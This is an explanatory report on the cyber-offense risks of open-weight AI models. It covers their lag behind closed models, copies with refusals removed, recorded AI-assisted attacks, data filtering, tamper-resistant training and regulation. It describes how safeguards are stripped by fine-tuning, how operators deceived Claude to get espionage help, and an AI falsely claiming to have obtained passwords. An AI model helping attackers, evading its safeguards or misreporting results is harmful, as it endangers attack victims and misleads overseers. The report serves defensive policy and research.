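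| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, internal tests | Cyber ability, open models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | Cyber ability, GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

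Kimi K3.1 Pro's result fits these figures. When it came out in October, it matched a model from June, a lag of four months, or five if counted to the release of its weights in November. UK AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

The measured lag of open models can depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares general ability on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for a public test, even without meaning to, so public scores may make open models look closer than they are. UK AISI, by contrast, made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

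Open models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. In April 2026, UK AISI saw two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, make some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever measured. If open models stay about six months behind, everyone will have access to similar abilities about six months later, including people no provider would approve. Until then, defenders have a head start if they can use the closed models.

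The lag measures only when an open model becomes available, so it leaves out whether attackers can afford to run it. People who lack the hardware for the largest open models can pay a hosting company to run them. At the developers' listed prices, UK AISI estimated that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, though it did not get as far. At these prices, lack of skill and the risk of being caught probably deter more attackers than computing costs do.

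### Altered models in circulation

An attacker may not need an altered model. CAISI gave 30 requests with an openly malicious or unauthorized purpose to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop exploits as an agent without stating a malicious purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive security tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI.

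Removing refusals from a model like this mainly makes it answer users who admit bad intentions. That could still matter to a beginner who doesn't know how to describe the work in technical terms. CAISI did not test altered copies, so its figures don't measure the difference.

Copies of open models with their refusals removed are easy to find. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety company, investigated some of them. The Financial Times report, reprinted in the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, describes an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 that wrote code for stealing credit card details. The journalists also removed the refusals from a Llama 3.3 model in under ten minutes.

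The maker of one removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, and that users had downloaded these 13 million times. Both figures are his own, and neither is a count of attackers, since people also want such models for fiction, research or security work that other models refuse. The number of downloads also differs from the number of users. One person may download a model many times, and a program may fetch a fresh copy each time it starts, but a single copy can serve thousands of users if someone puts it online as a service.

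The investigation shows that altered models are widely available and will answer requests that the originals refuse. It is weaker evidence of what they can do, because the newspaper did not report whether the credit card code worked. Google told the newspaper that the removal of refusals is a known problem for all open models. GitHub defended its permissive rule by saying that code which could be used to develop malware has educational value.

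In a July 2026 study, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to prevent terrorist use of the internet, graded nearly 2,500 answers that 27 models gave to requests for help with terrorism. Across all the models, 57% of the answers were full refusals. The two altered models in the study complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

This finding supports the fine-tuning experiments' evidence that altered models answer almost anything. But the study covered only two such models, and its requests were about terrorism in general rather than attack code. Each test was also a single question and answer, so we can infer little from the results about whether a model could work through a network for hours.

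### Attacks on record

The best-documented AI-assisted attacks involved hosted assistants. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The same report described a seller who had used Claude to develop ransomware, apparently without the skill to write it alone, and offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200.

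Anthropic disclosed a larger operation in November 2025. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to spy on about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. The operators deceived Claude about who they were and what the work was for. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* lists this as the first documented large-scale espionage campaign run mostly by AI, with Claude automating 80–90% of the operation.

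That percentage is Anthropic's estimate of the share of the work, not of the skill or judgement. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could use to check its account. Even so, the case is strong evidence that refusals alone don't stop a skilled group, because Claude had safety training and the operators got its help anyway. It also shows the value of monitoring, since Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims.

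OpenAI's October 2025 threat report described more modest effects. It found that attackers mostly "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster, and that OpenAI's models had not given them new offensive abilities. This finding is more than a year old and covers only the misuse OpenAI detected. Both companies' reports could be right, because a few groups may use a model far more effectively than the rest.

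In November 2025, Google's threat researchers reported that hackers linked to the Russian government had attacked Ukraine with malware that sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model, while running. Tian and colleagues had removed most refusals from a model in this family, but Google did not report that the hackers had altered theirs. The hackers used the model through Hugging Face's online service instead of running a private copy. Each request could look like ordinary computer administration, so the model would have been unlikely to refuse.

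Altered open models have appeared in criminal markets too. In 2023 the security firm SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that its seller had reportedly built by training the open model GPT-J on material about malware. SlashNext tested it by asking for a fraudulent email, which is much easier than breaking into a network. In 2025 another security firm, Cato Networks, found that a later product under the same name ran on xAI's hosted model Grok. A seller's claim to have a private, unrestricted model is therefore poor evidence of what customers are using.

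| Case | Model | Who ran the model |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion, 2025 | Claude, through Claude Code | Anthropic |
| Espionage against about 30 targets, 2025 | Claude, through Claude Code | Anthropic |
| Malware used against Ukraine, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder, with no reported alteration | A service reached through Hugging Face |
| Original WormGPT, 2023 | GPT-J, reportedly altered | The seller |
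| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI models in an internal evaluation | OpenAI |

No criminal was behind the break-in at Hugging Face, but it shows how the same open model can help both attackers and defenders. According to The Next Web, the company defended itself with GLM-5.2, which had refused none of SaferAI's offensive tasks.

Anthropic's 2026 threat report also covers its own hosted models. Among these cases, only the original WormGPT was an altered open model, and SlashNext did not link it to a specific break-in.

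### Why private use is hard to count

Attacks with altered models may be more common than the few known cases suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI can search their records for misuse, and both publish some of what they find, but nobody keeps such records for a model running on an attacker's own computer. Investigators normally can't tell from an exploit or a phishing message which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it.

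Differences in detection can make hosted assistants seem to account for a larger share of misuse than they do. Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 operations with hosted assistants and 1,000 with private copies of open models. If providers detect 20% of the first group and investigators identify the model in 1% of the second, the public will hear of 200 hosted cases and 10 private ones. About 95% of the known cases would involve hosted assistants, even though attackers used both equally often.

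Investigators can sometimes find evidence of private use, for example when police seize a computer with the model on it. The malware used against Ukraine was easier to trace because it contacted an outside service, and anyone who captured a copy could see which model it requested. Malware written in advance with a private model would contain no such request.

Open models that run on a hosting company's servers should be easier to monitor, but only if the company checks how they are used. Ament and colleagues paid outside providers to run GLM-5.3 while it developed its attacks on Firefox. They had described the task as a security exercise, but say their activity was otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's. No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, intervened.

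## Protections for open models, and their limits

A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model may not check how customers use it, and a person with a private copy can switch off any filter that came with it. The developer's most durable protections are therefore those it builds into the model during training. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data or try to make refusals harder to remove. It can also keep the weights private.

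### Filtering the training data

Safety training teaches a model not to use some of its knowledge. If the model never acquired that knowledge, an attacker who removes its refusals still has to teach it the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this idea on biology. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from all the text, and others from versions with material related to biological weapons removed.

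A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. The researchers could then delete all the rest or use a small classifier to choose which to delete. Deleting all of them, the stricter option, removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. Filtering added less than 1% to the total computation.

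The stricter version of the filter removed much more than the relevant material, although the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* describes the filter as removing only that material. The stricter version deleted 9.36% of the documents, compared with 4.96% when the researchers used the classifier in the final stage, because the classifier labeled nearly half of the flagged documents harmless.

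The researchers measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons. A model can get 46% of the original set right without knowing the subject, by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version that did not show the model the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Filtering did not measurably harm their knowledge of other subjects.

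The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, using about 24,000 documents on the subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps (small adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text did not give them the missing knowledge either.

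Training for 10,000 steps does not take much computing in absolute terms, and the researchers' own attempts took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be the bigger obstacle. The group that made the dataset they used reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. Removing a refusal can be far cheaper than restoring missing knowledge. Qi and colleagues weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples for less than $0.20.

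But a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well when each question came with a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could too, so the model may add little.

Filtering also doesn't teach a model to refuse. When other researchers filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to persuade to give harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to comply. A filtered model might agree to a dangerous request but answer it badly.

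The researchers also tried adding false information about dangerous biology to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the knowledge test. They suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing.

The study is good evidence that filtering can keep factual knowledge out of a small model. However, the models were weaker than other open models of their size and had not been trained to follow instructions. Multiple-choice questions also test only part of what an attacker would need.

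### Whether filtering works for hacking

Filtering will probably work less well for attack code than for biology. Facts about a particular virus appear in relatively few documents, but the knowledge behind an exploit is spread throughout ordinary programming material. To repair a function that can write outside its allotted memory, a programmer learns why this can happen, which is much of what an attacker needs to know about the flaw. Writing an exploit also depends on general skills such as reading unfamiliar code and debugging. A filter strict enough to remove all of this would produce a model that is poor at coding and writes less secure code.

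Coding agents also get much of their information from the task itself. An agent looking for a flaw usually has the program's source code. In the biology study, filtering was least effective when the model received the relevant information with the question.

Moonshot tried a form of filtering with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 that used far more computing in its later training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of subjects. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as this training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

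Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. But the exercises included security tasks, so its hacking ability did not come only from learning to program.

Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for other models.

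| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |

The removal reduced the new model's improvement over Kimi K3 by only about a sixth, from 57 percentage points to nearly 48.

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker might make up for that with more attempts. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the released model would need five attempts to do at least as well as the other version did in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the released model may never complete some of them, but an attacker with a private copy can make extra attempts at many of the others.

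The result is weak evidence against filtering out unwanted material from the start, as O'Brien and colleagues did, because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on a model that had already been pretrained. Filtering from the start for a model of Kimi's size would mean choosing what to remove before the most expensive stage of training, and repeating that stage if the choice was wrong. Moonshot's comparison also covers the model only as released, so it does not show whether someone could train the missing skills back in.

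Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would raise the upper limit of AI's hacking ability, though it did not claim to have made the model harmless. It argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. UK AISI's tests only partly support that argument, since K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5, which was only four months older. K3.1 Pro also refused none of the tasks, so its slightly reduced ability was almost its only protection.

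On Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro scored above DeepSeek's open model before the removal and below it afterward. This fits the company's aim, but an attacker could download DeepSeek's slightly better model instead. The comparison is still valuable because developers rarely publish results for the same model with and without a safeguard. Maier suggests asking other companies for the same figures.

### Making refusals harder to remove

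Tamper-resistant training starts from a finished model and tries to make its protections survive later changes to the weights. In one common design, the developer repeatedly makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples and measures how harmful it has become. The developer then adjusts the original so that future copies will hold up better:

total loss = harmfulness after the simulated attack + λ × loss on ordinary tasks

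The second term keeps the model useful, and λ sets how strongly that term counts. Another design tries to arrange the model's weights so that any fine-tuning that makes harmful answers more likely also damages the model's general abilities.

These defences have done poorly so far. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute said a few dozen training examples could undo the existing methods within minutes. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that well-known defences can also fail against simpler attacks than those they were built to resist.

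Open models are hard to protect partly because a developer can train only against attacks it has thought of, while an attacker can study the finished model and choose a different attack. The model's offensive-security knowledge also stays in the weights, so an attacker needs only one overlooked way to reach it.

Making a model resist tampering can also make it less capable. O'Brien and colleagues left one leading method out of their comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate to run, and earlier studies had found that it made models less fluent and less capable. In TamperBench, the modified Llama model that kept the most refusals had also lost most of its measured knowledge.

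Defences added after training may work better when combined with filtering. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. On its own, it quickly stopped working when they trained the model on harmless text. Adding it to a filtered model increased resistance to several attacks and made the model much worse at using dangerous passages included with a question, but no combination withstood every attack they tried.

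### Protecting refusals when the provider runs the training

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service has an advantage over a developer that publishes weights, because the company controls the training process. Tian and colleagues designed SAFEHOLD, a defence for such services, to address two problems they had found in code models. The models often complied with requests they could still identify as harmful, and they sometimes began to refuse but then helped anyway.

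Before training starts, the provider prepares eight harmful requests with suitable refusals. These stay the same whatever data the customer submits. SAFEHOLD then adds two terms to the usual loss:

total loss = loss on the customer's examples + a × change in the first-token probabilities + b × loss on the complete refusals

For each of the provider's requests, the first added term penalises the new model if its first-token probabilities drift from those of a frozen copy of the original. This preserves the model's tendency to begin with a refusal. The second added term trains the model on whole refusals, so that it learns to continue refusing after the opening words. The weights *a* and *b* control how strongly the two terms count relative to the customer's data.

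SAFEHOLD lowered compliance with harmful requests by an average of 72 percentage points compared with the same fine-tuning without a defence. A reduction of that size would, for example, lower compliance from 95% to 23%. The best of the five other defences compared reduced compliance by about 48 points and the worst by about 1. Using both terms worked better than using either alone in all 15 combinations of model and test.

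On average, SAFEHOLD's protected models refused only 2.73% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the result above did not come from refusing everything. They also solved about 10 percentage points more ordinary programming tasks than the unprotected models.

SAFEHOLD offers no protection against someone who has downloaded the weights, because that person can leave out the extra terms. It could still help a company that fine-tunes an open model for legitimate work and wants to keep the model's refusals. Cao and colleagues' experiments showed that fine-tuning on ordinary programming data can weaken refusals by accident.

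The same protection may be unhelpful to penetration testers, because SAFEHOLD keeps the model close to its original behaviour and could preserve refusals of legitimate requests along with justified ones. A provider could offer verified security firms a less restrictive version, but would then have to decide which refusals to protect.

### Testing before release, and releasing in stages

None of these protections is reliable once the weights are public, so a developer needs to know before release what an altered version could do. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is one such test. The UK AI Security Institute calls this testing a crucial step for open releases and recommends giving auditors full access to the model so that they can modify it. Its researchers rate these audits and the filtering of training data among the most important measures available, though they describe the ratings as best guesses.

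The idea has broad support. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list it among the priorities in the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The agenda describes careful filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. But it is explicitly not a policy document, and it is harder to agree on what test result should stop a release than on whether the test matters.

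In a staged release, a developer first offers the model on its own servers, watches how people use it, and has time to act on what it learns. It publishes the weights later if the results are acceptable. Moonshot did something similar when it made K3.1 Pro available on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November.

Twelve days is little time to learn about misuse. The UK AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on security tasks, so the delay lengthened defenders' head start by at most a tenth. More importantly, Moonshot announced the date in advance, and a staged release works as a safeguard only if the developer is prepared to postpone or cancel the last stage.

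### The argument over publishing weights

The argument for withholding the most capable models is that a developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. When the possible harm is severe and the tests are uncertain, this is a strong reason to wait.

Withholding weights also has drawbacks, including for safety research. Most of the experiments that showed how refusals fail, and where inside a model, needed access to the weights. Without open models, outsiders would know much less about these weaknesses, some of which closed models may share. Developers could give selected researchers private access instead, but independent researchers would then need a company's permission to study its product.

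Restricting open models also has drawbacks for defenders. During the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company used open models when hosted ones refused parts of the work. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations check their own software, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which cites Reuters. Maier gives the example of old code that rarely gets a security review. These benefits are largest for models that are good at finding flaws, which are also the most useful to attackers.

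Gomes (2026) objects more broadly, in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, that restrictions move the risk elsewhere, because people who lose access to open models will turn to suppliers and channels with less oversight. He adds that most countries cannot train a leading model. Only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the chips used for AI, and China and the United States together have nearly as many such centres as the rest of the world. For many governments and companies, adapting an open model is the only alternative to depending on a foreign provider.

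The argument about dependence is stronger than the one about displaced risk. Much of the evidence for displacement concerns other kinds of restriction, such as US export controls on chips. One smuggling network moved at least $160 million worth of controlled chips, which shows that determined buyers evade controls. It doesn't show that total misuse would be as high if fewer capable models were available to download.

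Gomes also argues that restricting open weights does not address the real weakness, because fine-tuning can remove refusals from hosted models too. That was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. But the two cases are not equivalent, because a hosting company can inspect the customer's data, use a defence such as SAFEHOLD, test the fine-tuned model and close the account.

Gomes proposes putting the controls in hardware instead. Chips would keep a verifiable record of large computing jobs, and computers without such a record could do only a limited amount of work. This might help governments detect the training of a powerful new model. It would do much less to stop people from removing refusals, because that takes so little computing that it would go unnoticed among ordinary jobs, and because people could keep using chips they already own.

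Withholding one model delays attackers only until another developer publishes something equally good. If Moonshot had never released K3.1 Pro, attackers could still have downloaded DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored higher on Moonshot's own test. A limit that covered all the leading developers could delay attackers longer, but those developers work under several competing governments.

People on both sides can support better preparation for misuse. Bengio and colleagues say in the Singapore Consensus that prevention alone can't be relied on once weights are public, and they call for faster repair of vulnerabilities. They also want tools for tracing harmful models, which would make private use easier to detect. The UK AI Security Institute compares such tools to fingerprinting. People can evade the tools with some effort, but the tools may still help investigators, provided the sites that distribute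 models adopt them.

### Rules in the EU, UK, US and China

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found in February that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Under its AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level that only very large models reach. Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks. The Act exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they exceed this level.

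The rules do much less about people who alter a model afterwards. According to Gomes, the European Commission's guidelines give a provider's duties to someone who modifies a model only if the change is significant, and suggest a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original. Even the long retraining in the biology study used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and removing refusals usually takes far less. A company that sells a product containing an altered model may still be liable for the damage it causes, but that is unlikely to deter a criminal.

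The UK has relied mainly on testing and advice. The UK AI Security Institute studies protections, publishes estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones, and lists not publishing high-risk systems as an option. It also recognises the benefits of open models, so its position is closer to managing releases than to opposing them.

The US government has encouraged American companies to publish open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 described them as important for research and for the country's influence, and gave CAISI a role in evaluating the security risks of advanced models. Evaluators can have little time to test a model before its weights are released. UK AISI and CAISI, which jointly tested Kimi K3, reported that Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The institutes could warn people about the model's abilities, but Moonshot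 decided whether to publish it.

Several of the leading publishers of open models are based in China. *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, says that many in the industry had expected advanced AI to be almost entirely closed, and that Kimi K3 sharpened the debate.

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls that could affect such releases. InternetUA reports that the plan would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malware with AI, and restrict exports of tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. The proposal mentions the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core state systems. Moonshot announced its cuts to K3.1 Pro about a week later, but the timing alone doesn't show that the proposal caused them. The effect on open models would depend largely on whether the final rules cover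 general coding models, which can write malware and find vulnerabilities without having been built for either, and on whether putting weights online counts as exporting them.
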